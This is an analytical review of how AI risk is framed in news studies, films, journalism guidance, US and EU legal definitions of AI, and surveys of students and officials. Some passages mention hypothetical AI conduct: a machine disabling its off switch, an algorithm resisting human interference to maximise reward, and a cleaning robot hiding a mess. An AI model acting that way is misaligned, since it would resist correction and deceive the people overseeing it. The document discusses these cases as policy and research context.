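The most useful figures on present harms and existential risk come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out those that reported a negative impact. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The model then sorted the impacts into categories, and an article could count in more than one:

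| Category of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, mainly economic harm and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, mainly privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as toxic speech and sexual images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category is fairly broad, covering loss of control and AI that works against human interests as well as extinction. Even so, it contains only about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 Allaham and colleagues started with.

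These figures are approximate. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders, and Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. If a third of the articles it classed as existential did not belong there, and it missed a quarter of those that did, the true share would be about 6.4%, still far below the share for societal risks. A more serious problem may be that the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Newspapers with paywalls may cover AI differently.

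*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compared US outlets by political leaning and found that they can raise very different complaints within the same category of risk. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 36.1% of the articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones. But the right-wing outlets objected to Google's Gemini showing the American founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. On the safety of AI systems, left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, and right-wing outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind.

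Only about 460 of the 7,893 US articles came from right-wing outlets, so the percentages for those outlets are less certain than the others. Textbooks and popular explainers probably did not cause this split, since reporters on both sides could read the same ones. The politics of the reporters or their readers is a more likely cause.

Some of the worry in news coverage of AI may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories tended towards morals about risk, greed and bias, while outlets elsewhere put more emphasis on progress and cooperation. Yet the North American outlets were more negative about other subjects than about AI. Their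 articles about AI had an estimated 33% chance of being negative in tone, compared with 41% for a sample of their articles on other topics. In the other regions, the chance for articles about AI was between 13% and 15%.

North American articles about AI were also more likely to carry a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. This adjustment probably removes too much of the gap, because warning readers about AI usually makes an article sound negative. The comparison with other topics is more convincing, and it suggests that Americans and Canadians who follow the news would read plenty of cautionary stories about AI even if their reporters found it no more worrying than other topics.

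Several studies also cast doubt on the idea that newspapers mostly hype AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US dailies were generally cautious and focused on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found less hype than critics had assumed, but the coverage repeatedly treated AI's advance as inevitable. Urban's image of a road gives a similar impression, though reporters could just as well have picked it up from company executives.

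The ladder may not be the main way people organise the subject. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It identifies three main debates: whether AI's abilities come from its designers or emerge from sheer scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development. The debate about tools and minds is close to the one Searle started in 1980, before "strong AI" came to mean a level of ability.

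The articles Allaham and colleagues studied end in October 2024, and those Piper and Pearman studied end a month earlier. AI has become much more capable since then, so existential risk may well take up a different share of the coverage in 2026.

### Robots in films and headlines

In 2018 the Royal Society published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, by Stephen Cave, Claire Craig, Kanta Dihal and colleagues. They observed that popular English-language stories tend to give AI a human-like body and to be either wildly hopeful or fearful. They worried that such stories would inflate expectations and distract people from problems that ordinary software was already causing. Their concern was reasonable, but the report drew on workshops and earlier research and did not measure how films affected audiences.

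In the second part of the Wait But Why essay, Urban worries about nearly the opposite effect, arguing that unrealistic films have made people take AI less seriously. Urban borrows a comparison from the writer James Barrat, who likened warnings about AI to a public health agency's warning about vampires. If the Royal Society report is right, people who watch a lot of science fiction should be more afraid of robots and less concerned about biased software, whereas Urban's argument implies that they should be less afraid of AI in general. The same film could also affect two viewers in these different ways.

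Some journalists have used film imagery. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a 2023 headline containing the words "Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator". Such headlines are memorable but may not be typical. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. It found that journalists described AI as though it had a mind, but that this was not the dominant way of writing about it. The practice varied more by outlet than by region. The paper argues against condemning all such language, because it can be a convenient shorthand or part of a criticism as well as a way of repeating a company's hype.

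*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) relates people's exposure to AI in news and entertainment to their expectations about AGI. People who already find AI frightening may choose different films and articles, so even a reliable link between exposure and expectations would not show that the films or articles changed anyone's mind.

### What journalists learn about AI

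Some guidance on covering AI is written specifically for journalists. The Associated Press added a section on AI to its Stylebook in 2023, advising reporters not to attribute human characteristics to AI tools or use gendered pronouns for them. In a 2022 checklist of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised articles for repeating companies' claims without question and for including pictures of robots when the subject had nothing to do with robots.

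The advice to avoid describing machines in human terms discourages the image of an angry robot, but it can also make Russell's argument harder to explain, and an editor who applied it strictly could remove the argument entirely. The textbook account of a rational agent uses words such as "goal" and "prefers", and without them it is difficult to explain why a machine might disable its off switch.

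Briefly's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* offers advice on handling such a claim. The writer expects an executive from a leading AI company to make it soon, on a stage in front of a screen of benchmark scores, and fears that the news media will not be ready. Because definitions of AGI differ so much, a prepared reporter would first ask which one the executive meant.

The same writer tells journalists to be wary of companies' vocabulary, citing "reasoning" models, which in the writer's view do not reason but only break queries down and spend longer on them. This objection is about how the models work, while Russell and Norvig's concept of a rational agent focuses on how well they perform. A reporter who dismissed "reasoning" as marketing could miss a real improvement in performance.

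Reporters can also take courses on AI. The Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series teaches them to investigate AI, with an emphasis on holding companies and governments to account. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, which has also paid for research on catastrophic risks from AI. Freethink argues that the rationalist and effective altruist communities shape the debate about AI risk and that coverage should reflect this.

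A reporter from one programme may therefore look first for a biased welfare algorithm, and a reporter from another for a model that resists being switched off. But the reporters may have applied to those programmes because they already cared about those risks. A fair test would compare the articles that Tarbell fellows write after their training with articles by applicants who narrowly missed a place. Allaham and colleagues group articles by country and the outlet's politics, and Piper and Pearman group theirs by region, so neither study can show whether trained reporters cover AI risk differently.

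## Definitions and risk rankings in laws and policy documents

Three of the four approaches to AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook are now part of US law. White House officials summarised the four in 2016, and members of Congress edited that summary in two bills that failed. Congress then put a shorter version into a defence act in 2018. The definition in the EU's AI Act comes from the OECD, whose experts also drew on the textbook. These officials copied much less of what Russell and Norvig had written about risk. To rank the dangers of AI, they relied at first on the scale from narrow to general AI, and later on the category of general-purpose AI.

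### From the textbook to a defence act

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report says that no single definition of AI is accepted by all practitioners, and it offers several. One is the list of four approaches from "a popular AI textbook", identified in a footnote as the third edition of Russell and Norvig's book. The report gives a few examples of each approach.

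On 12 December 2017, Representative John Delaney and six colleagues introduced H.R. 4625, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, to create a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AI. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced a companion bill, S. 2217, with the same definitions. Neither bill became law, but in August 2018 Congress put a condensed version of their definition of AI into section 238(g) of its annual defence act, which it named after Senator John McCain.

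| | White House report, 2016 | Bills of December 2017 | Section 238(g), 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking humanly | "systems that think like humans", such as "cognitive architectures and neural networks" | Same label, same examples | "designed to think or act like a human", same examples |
| Acting humanly | "systems that act like humans", such as those that pass the Turing test | Same label; adds "or other comparable test" | Shares the line above; no Turing test |
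| Thinking rationally | "systems that think rationally", such as logic solvers | Missing | Missing |
| Acting rationally | "systems that act rationally", such as "intelligent software agents and embodied robots" | Same label, same examples | "designed to act rationally", same examples in the singular |
| Additions | None | Systems that work "under varying and unpredictable circumstances" or learn from experience; techniques that "approximate some cognitive task" | Both, slightly reworded |
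| Narrow and general AI | Definitions of both | Definitions of both | No definition of either |

The examples show that the bills' drafters worked from the White House report, or from something that copied it, rather than directly from the textbook. Russell and Norvig's old table contains quotations from other writers, not lists of technologies. In the bills, the line on acting rationally ends with the same seven activities as the White House report, in the same order, from perception and planning to decision-making and acting. The drafters also took all four of the report's examples of narrow AI: strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition.

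The bills define general AI slightly more strictly than the White House does. The White House definition requires a system to match a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks". The bills also require it to match a person's emotional and social behaviour, so a machine that could do every office job but could not comfort a colleague would not qualify.

White House staff may not have consulted the third edition either. They used the second edition's labels, perhaps from an old copy or lecture slides, but cited the third. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, draws on an even older edition. It sets section 238(g) beside a table of the four approaches. The table's quotation for acting rationally, by Luger and Stubblefield, comes from the table in the first edition (1995) and also appears on the Basel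 slides.

In the defence act, Congress left out the bills' statement that the more human-like a system is at its tasks, "the more it can be said to use artificial intelligence". It also changed "act rationally" to "designed to act rationally", so a program can qualify by its purpose even if it performs badly. This change is sensible because no real machine is perfectly rational. The omission of "think rationally" probably makes little legal difference, because the definition starts with "includes", so the list is not meant to be complete. A logic solver could also count as a technique "designed to approximate a cognitive task".

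Other drafters then adopted the definition in section 238(g), usually by citing it instead of repeating it. Congress did so in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, both of which concern federal agencies' use of AI. President Trump's December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government uses the definition as a reference point.

The best-documented effects of the definition are on budgets and organisation. In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a 2026 handbook of legal definitions, Mark Dalton says the definition helped the Department of Defense set up a joint AI centre, track its AI spending and justify spending more. Dalton also thinks the definition is so broad that it invites "AI washing", in which people relabel ordinary software as AI to get money or prestige, and that it is too imprecise to work well in regulations.

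The history of the text suggests that the five-part structure came from someone shortening a list from a failed bill. Dalton instead reads it as a sign that the department "grappled seriously with AI's conceptual breadth". As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, Congress also told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI within a year, which suggests that Congress did not consider the matter settled.

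### What copying proves

Dalton's entry belongs to *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook published by Aspen Digital. In its opening chapters, Garcia and Tursman explain that nearly all legal definitions of AI belong to one of four definition lineages, or families that descend from one earlier text. Section 238(g) started one and the OECD another. The third comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill about "automated decision systems", whose drafters cared about what a decision does to people and not about how the software works. The fourth is general-purpose AI. (Tursman dates the first definition of AI in Congress to the defence act, but the bills of December 2017 came four months before its introduction.)

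Based on conversations with legislative staff, the handbook reports that drafters often reuse definitions whole or with light changes, and can see little of the assumptions behind them. Shared wording is therefore limited evidence of shared assumptions. The 2017 bills list the same seven activities in the same order as the White House report, which is excellent evidence that their drafters copied it. The footnote is excellent evidence that the people who wrote the report knew of the textbook. Neither shows that any of these people thought about AI as Russell and Norvig do.

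The sponsors defined general AI and asked the advisory committee for advice on its development, but they left loss of control out of the twelve subjects they named for the committee to study. Those subjects include investment, jobs, bias, ethical standards, privacy and the government's use of large data sets. The bills describe robots that "achieve goals" but do not address what happens if the goals are wrong.

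Finding out whether the textbook's definition changed the drafters' minds would require some record of their earlier views, plus either their early drafts and correspondence or interviews with them. Surveys of legislators about AI risk are a better guide to their beliefs than the definitions in the bills they sponsor.

### The ladder in the 2016 White House report

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* used the four approaches to explain what AI is, but it used the ladder to decide which dangers deserved attention. It described "remarkable progress" in narrow AI and a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and did not expect general AI for at least decades. It then discussed the possibility of machines improving themselves until people could neither understand nor control them, and noted that this scenario had "long been the subject of science fiction stories". It concluded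 that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

They gave a better reason than the date, arguing that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They said the best way to prepare for the extreme risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and to fund some research on longer-term capabilities. If that is right, policymakers can choose near-term policies without settling when general AI will arrive.

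The argument works for policies that help with both kinds of risk. For example, engineers who learn to make a driverless car fail safely may learn something useful about more capable systems. But the argument does not work for policies that make sense only if the extreme risk is real. A rule barring companies from training a much stronger system until they can prove they control their present one would be very expensive, and pointless if superintelligence were impossible. A government considering such a rule has to decide how seriously to take the danger.

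The 2016 White House report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" also gave a more confident timeline than its evidence supported. It described "at least decades" as the consensus of private-sector experts, but a footnote said expert opinion ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries from now. The report also cited a survey with a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, the same as in the Müller and Bostrom survey in Urban's essay.

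President Obama made a similar case in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, perhaps three to five decades away, so that later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". This assumes that the warning comes early enough. If learning to control such machines takes 20 years of research and the benchmarks give 10 years' notice, a government that waits for the benchmarks will start 10 years too late.

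The researchers the White House consulted suggested three kinds of milestone, so the ladder gave officials signs of progress to watch for as well as a reason not to worry. The milestones were success at broader and less structured tasks, such as all the housework a person can do; a single method that could do work for which engineers had needed several; and progress on particular technical problems, above all transferring what a system has learned in one area to another. By 2026 large language models had taken the field a long way towards the second milestone.

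### Replies to the White House

In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI, the organisation most worried about superintelligence, called the White House report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI also noted that the report discussed the problems in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One of these is a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it, a small, present-day case of a machine with a badly chosen objective. The report therefore included Russell's worry about fixed objectives in some form, though not in its passage on superintelligence.

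Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the report "wisely ignores" the singularity. He also wanted the government to teach the public the difference between narrow and general AI. Bundy thought that nobody could sensibly debate the singularity without knowing that a machine can play Go brilliantly and still be unable to drive a car. It is natural to assume otherwise, because all the intelligent beings people knew before AI had general intelligence.

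Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, criticized the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. He argued that the officials had made weak recommendations on transparency because they underestimated AI's impact. He wanted the public to learn about AI and to control its development democratically. Hibbard thought a correct view of the long term called for stronger rules at once, which challenges the claim that the right policies are the same whatever one believes about the long term.

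The officials had asked for comments before they wrote, and the excerpts MIRI published show that people understood the danger differently. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI because, he wrote, they rest on the idea that a machine can acquire "a will and consciousness of its own". Without mentioning consciousness, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute asked how to stop an algorithm from resisting human interference "in an attempt to maximise its future reward", and how to keep a system from taking its objective too literally. Day's argument does not address these problems, which require only a rational agent.

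Other respondents relied on the ladder of narrow, general and superintelligent AI. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belong in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs" and praised the benefits of narrow AI such as Siri. He abbreviated the three levels as ANI, AGI and ASI, as Urban had in 2015, although shared abbreviations are weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared joke or quotation would be. AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also asked for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and warned that machines were starting to make decisions faster than people could monitor them. It regarded loss of control as a problem that AI shares with other autonomous systems, and so one that engineers could start work on immediately. Ian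 Goodfellow, then at OpenAI and a co-author of *Deep Learning*, recommended public funding for research on systems that learn what people want.

### The OECD definition

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles on AI on 22 May 2019. Their definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, does not compare machines with people. It is close to the textbook's rational agent, and even closer to the standard model because people supply the objectives.

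In its 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the OECD says that its description of an AI system builds on the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, an AI system consists of sensors that collect information, "operational logic" that interprets it for a given set of objectives, and actuators that change the environment. Russell and Norvig's agent also has sensors and actuators. The heading, "Machines that perceive, reason, and act", echoes a 1992 definition by Patrick Winston that Russell and Norvig had quoted among definitions of AI as thinking rationally.

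In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found that most of the official definitions went back to a few texts, above all Russell and Norvig's third edition and the OECD's 2019 work. This copying had helped countries to agree, but it had also spread the ambiguities of the originals.

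The older definitions describe a whole agent and do not distinguish an AI model from an AI system, but lawmakers now give different duties to the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the makers of the underlying model, because parts the developers had added led the model to produce the material. A definition written for a self-contained agent is little help in deciding such a case.

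Congress used the OECD's wording, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to Garcia and Tursman, many executive orders under both Biden and Trump rely on that act's definition of AI, and many proposed federal bills use that definition, the one in section 238(g), or both. Both definitions have roots in the same textbook, but section 238(g) lists several things that AI might be, while the 2020 act describes an agent with an objective.

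In November 2023 the OECD's members revised their definition, replacing "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and adding "content" to the list of outputs, which makes it clearer that chatbots and image generators count. A system now qualifies even if nobody wrote down its objective, for example because it learned the objective from training examples. According to the Living Library, a website on governance, Russell wrote an article for the OECD explaining the change. He had earlier criticised machines with fixed, human-supplied objectives, but this does not show that he proposed the new wording or that his criticism led to it. In its explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) said the aim was to keep the definition relevant and technically sound.

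The EU adopted the revised wording, with small changes, in its 2024 AI Act. The Act's preamble calls for a definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations, to give companies legal certainty and make agreement between countries easier. These are good reasons to copy a definition, and they don't depend on what the people who wrote it believe about machines.

The new phrase could matter for loss of control, because the 2020 federal definition, read literally, might not cover a machine that pursues an aim its makers never gave it. A court would probably still find the machine covered, on the grounds that people had defined the objective used in training. But the EU's definition clearly covers it, and so does Colorado's AI Act, which follows the revised text.

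The EU AI Act's definition of AI only determines whether the law applies, and it covers both spam filters and software that screens job applicants. Other parts of the Act rank risks by banning some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and putting strict conditions on others, such as screening job applicants.

### Human-like definitions and remote risks

A definition might still affect which risks officials notice. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, after using Russell and Norvig's four approaches to compare AI researchers' definitions of AI with those in policy documents.

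Krafft and colleagues recruited the researchers for two surveys in 2019, mostly through mailing lists. In the first, 98 researchers judged whether six technologies were based on AI. The share who agreed at least somewhat was 93% for Siri, 80% for automated licence plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, 11% for infrared cameras and zero for binoculars. The researchers could also write their own definition of AI, and 18 did. Krafft and colleagues classed 13 of these definitions (72%) as "ideal", their word for rational.

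Eighteen definitions are too few to represent the field, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56%. The second survey is stronger because the researchers all chose from the same options. Krafft and colleagues showed 86 researchers four definitions, one for each approach, and 65% preferred one of the two rational ones. Asked which approach was most important for characterising AI, 66% again chose a rational one. Krafft and colleagues got similar results when they repeated both surveys with people recruited through social media and their own contacts.

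The policy sample consisted of 40 English-language documents from a list of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation. Fifteen (38%) made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57% mainly compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, used the names of all four approaches as its definition.

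The difference between researchers and documents is probably real, but the percentages make it look more certain than it is. If each of the 25 remaining documents had one definition, 57% would be about 14 of them, and classifying two of them differently would remove the majority. The categories are also hard to apply. Krafft and colleagues give a definition from Google, "computer programming that learns and adapts", as an example of ideal thinking, although people also learn and adapt.

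As a check, Krafft and colleagues searched the definitions for the word "human" and found it in 62% of those from the documents and 28% of those from the researchers. This test would misclassify the OECD's 2019 definition, which uses the word only to describe who sets the system's objectives. Krafft and colleagues recommend that definition as a model for policymakers and consider it close to the researchers' view.

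"Policymakers" is also a loose term for those who wrote the documents, who included companies such as Microsoft and campaigning groups as well as governments. The study shows how organisations that published on AI policy defined AI between 2017 and 2019, but it did not include a survey of legislators.

Krafft and colleagues conclude from this difference that regulators who treat AI as human-like "may risk overemphasizing concern about future technologies" and neglect problems with systems already in use. This argument is partly persuasive. In earlier work, some of them had found that city employees did not regard licence plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI. If a law covers only machines that think like people, an official may well decide that it does not apply to licence plate readers, even if an error by one leads the police to pursue the wrong driver.

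The claim about remote risks is weaker. The main argument that people could lose control of AI concerns a rational agent with a fixed objective, and it applies equally to a machine that is nothing like a person. If definitions directed attention as Krafft and colleagues suggest, the definitions based on rationality that researchers prefer should lead people towards this argument, not away from it.

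Krafft and colleagues' data cannot show whether researchers who favoured human-like definitions of AI worried more about existential threats. In the first survey, 83% of researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI, 82% agreed about economic inequality, and only 42% agreed about an existential threat to humanity, but too few of them wrote definitions to test for a link. The second survey had enough answers about definitions but did not ask about risks. Krafft and colleagues also did not count how much space the 40 documents gave to each kind of risk.

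If anything, the American documents of 2016 and 2017 suggest the opposite, that a human-like picture of AI can make the remote risk easier to dismiss, though these are only a few cases. The sponsors of the 2017 bills treated likeness to people as a measure of how much AI a system uses, and then asked for studies of jobs, bias and privacy. The Chamber of Commerce pictured rogue AI as a conscious machine and therefore saw nothing to fear.

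### From general AI to general-purpose AI

Official introductions to AI continued to distinguish narrow from general AI after 2016. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service told members of Congress that all current systems were narrow and that experts generally expected general AI to be "many decades" away. It did not use these claims to rank risks as openly as the White House had. Most of the issues it raised, such as funding, competition with China and autonomous weapons, would have arisen with narrow systems alone.

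*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy* (Harris, Wells and Madrid, 2025), another briefing from the same service, described AI as "machine-based systems" that do tasks people commonly think require human intelligence. The phrase "machine-based systems" matches the OECD's wording. The rest is the textbook's "acting humanly" definition, which Congress had been reading about since at least the 2019 briefing. The two traditions fit together in one sentence because most readers do not need to choose between them.

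By then lawmakers had a category, general-purpose AI, that did not require them to say whether a machine matched a person. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Garcia and Tursman explain that the more uses a product has, the harder it is to decide who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. The maker of a calculator knows roughly what people will do with it, but the maker of a computer does not. US drafters called similar systems "frontier models" or "foundation models", the latter a term that Stanford researchers introduced in 2021.

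The EU sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's adjustable numbers and each fragment of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion such numbers that learns from 10 trillion fragments would therefore need:

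6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model would be just above the threshold. A company can do the calculation without comparing the model to human beings or waiting for agreement on what general intelligence is. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with less of it. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

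In 2016, White House officials treated loss of control as a problem that could wait because they associated it with general AI, which they saw as far beyond the narrow AI of the time. EU lawmakers associated it with a new category, general-purpose models, which companies were already selling when the AI Act passed. In the Act's preamble, they list "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks to watch for in these models, along with help in making chemical and biological weapons. Loss of control thus became something for companies to assess in their current products.

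The new vocabulary probably did not cause the change in ranking on its own. AI systems had become far more capable between 2016 and 2024, and hundreds of millions of people had tried a chatbot. Officials who still spoke only of narrow and general AI could have changed their ranking for these reasons too. But with the new term, officials could act without first declaring that general AI had arrived, which would have started an argument nobody could settle.

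The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Reports. Bengio and colleagues organise these around general-purpose AI too. In the first full edition, of January 2025, they list loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability and bias, whereas the White House report mentioned it in a passage about science fiction and dystopia. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

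By the 2026 edition, bias had lost its separate section. Both editions are about general-purpose AI, so the definition cannot explain that change.

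## Surveys of students, the public, researchers and officials

In surveys from 2022 to 2026, students, members of the public and local officials mostly worried more about jobs, privacy and misinformation than about machines that nobody can control. Hardly any surveyors asked what respondents had learned about AI in a course, though some recorded a rough substitute, such as degree subject or familiarity with technical terms. People who knew more about AI were sometimes more worried and sometimes less, depending on how surveyors measured knowledge and worry.

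### Students already taking AI courses

*Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 117 computing students at a large public university in the southeastern United States in fall 2024. Nearly 70% agreed with the statement "I worry about the ethical impact of current AI technology", and over 75% agreed with the same statement about future AI. But 79% expected future AI tools to bring more benefits than drawbacks. An earlier pilot, *Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (Weichert and Eldardiry), surveyed 41 of the 50 students in a machine-learning course. Of those who answered, 58% worried about present AI and 76% about future AI.

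An "ethical impact" can mean anything from a plagiarised essay to human extinction, so Weichert and colleagues also asked the 117 students to choose up to two worries from a list. When asked about the present, students most often chose deepfakes or misinformation, and data privacy. When asked about the future, they chose these 20% and 25% less often, respectively, and bias 42% less often. More of them chose job losses, wealth inequality, and AI's effects on people's emotions and behaviour.

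Weichert and colleagues suggest that students expect engineers to solve the technical problems, so that the social ones remain. This may be right, but the two questions differ in wording as well as date. The first was about the impacts students "most worry about now", and the second was about those that "will be most important in the future". A student might worry more about deepfakes and still judge that unemployment matters more to society, so part of the change in answers could come from the wording.

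Weichert and colleagues recruited students through courses on AI, machine learning and computing ethics, so their survey has no comparison group of untaught students. They compared the students with an earlier sample of the UK public on one statement, "Much of society will benefit from a future full of AI". The students averaged 3.64 out of 5 and the public averaged 3.44. But the samples also differ in country, age and date, any of which could explain a gap of 0.2.

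The 13 follow-up interviews give more detail about teaching. A student called Nick (the names are pseudonyms) reported trusting AI less after the university's compulsory computing ethics course. Francisco had taken it too but doubted that many students were worried yet. Brett remembered some ethics in Introduction to AI, while Kenny and Melissa remembered none outside the ethics course. Spencer used the idea of a progression from narrow to general AI as reassurance, saying people overestimated AI because "we have not achieved general intelligence yet". Six of the 13 called AI a "tool". Weichert and colleagues list several worries from the interviews, including jobs, over-reliance, false information and energy use, but not loss of control.

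### Risks with and without a name

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, provide a better comparison. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they surveyed 139 people, nearly all of them current students, mainly through a private US university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as "job displacement", from 1 to 5. They also rated the riskiness of ten uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owners' habits, with no indication of which risk each use was meant to illustrate. The table compares students by subject. Its first row averages the paper's figures for the 12 named risks.

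| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Computer science (48 students) | Data science or analytics (68) | Other subjects (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 named risks | 3.98 | 3.69 | 3.15 |
| All ten described uses | 3.14 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| Named: autonomous weapons | 4.08 | 3.99 | 2.74 |
| Described: drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.54 | 3.32 | 3.61 |
| Named: misuse or abuse | 4.33 | 4.03 | 3.30 |
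| Described: public surveillance with AI | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.74 |

Only the computing and data students recognised risks better when someone named them, although Yu and colleagues draw this conclusion about students in general. Students of other subjects gave the named risks and the described uses almost the same average rating, and the description of the drones worried them more than the phrase "autonomous weapons" did.

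One possible explanation is that computing courses teach students the vocabulary of risk without changing their beliefs much. A student who has heard in several lectures that privacy is a serious problem will give the word a high rating, but may see nothing wrong with a helpful device in the kitchen. Yu and colleagues prefer the explanation that technical knowledge makes students feel in control and therefore less sensitive to danger. The computing and data students were indeed more willing to use the systems described. They may also have judged those systems correctly, if a smart-home assistant is only a modest risk.

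Yu and colleagues' comparison group is weak. It has only 23 people, who got the link from other respondents, and some of them studied information technology or human-computer interaction. A student's degree subject also does not show which AI courses they took. The list of named risks does not include loss of control. The vaguest of the 12 items, "general AI risks", had the lowest average, 2.99.

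### Harvard and Beijing

In a 2024 survey of Harvard students, half worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority with the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording closely follows a public statement that many prominent AI researchers signed in May 2023. About half of the students who had taken a class on AI expected AI to exceed human abilities at almost all tasks within 30 years. This figure alone does not show that the classes influenced their views, because students who expect AI to become that powerful have more reason to take one.

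Students in Beijing were less worried about AI. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China, in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Seventeen per cent were worried that machines with AI could "eventually pose a threat to the human race", and 64% were not.

When Corvino and Li asked about possible causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when asked which AI risks concerned them most, the students gave existential risk the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two answers are consistent, since a student may think that extinction is the worst thing AI could do but that nuclear war is much more likely to cause it. A journalist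 could accurately report either that Chinese students rank AI last among threats to humanity or that they put extinction near the top of their AI fears.

Corvino and Li did not record students' AI courses either. They found that Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less inclined than Peking University students to believe that AI would one day be more intelligent than people. Tsinghua has a stronger scientific orientation, so the difference could come from the kind of student it attracts. The students had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have discouraged frank answers about government regulation, though it probably mattered less for questions about extinction.

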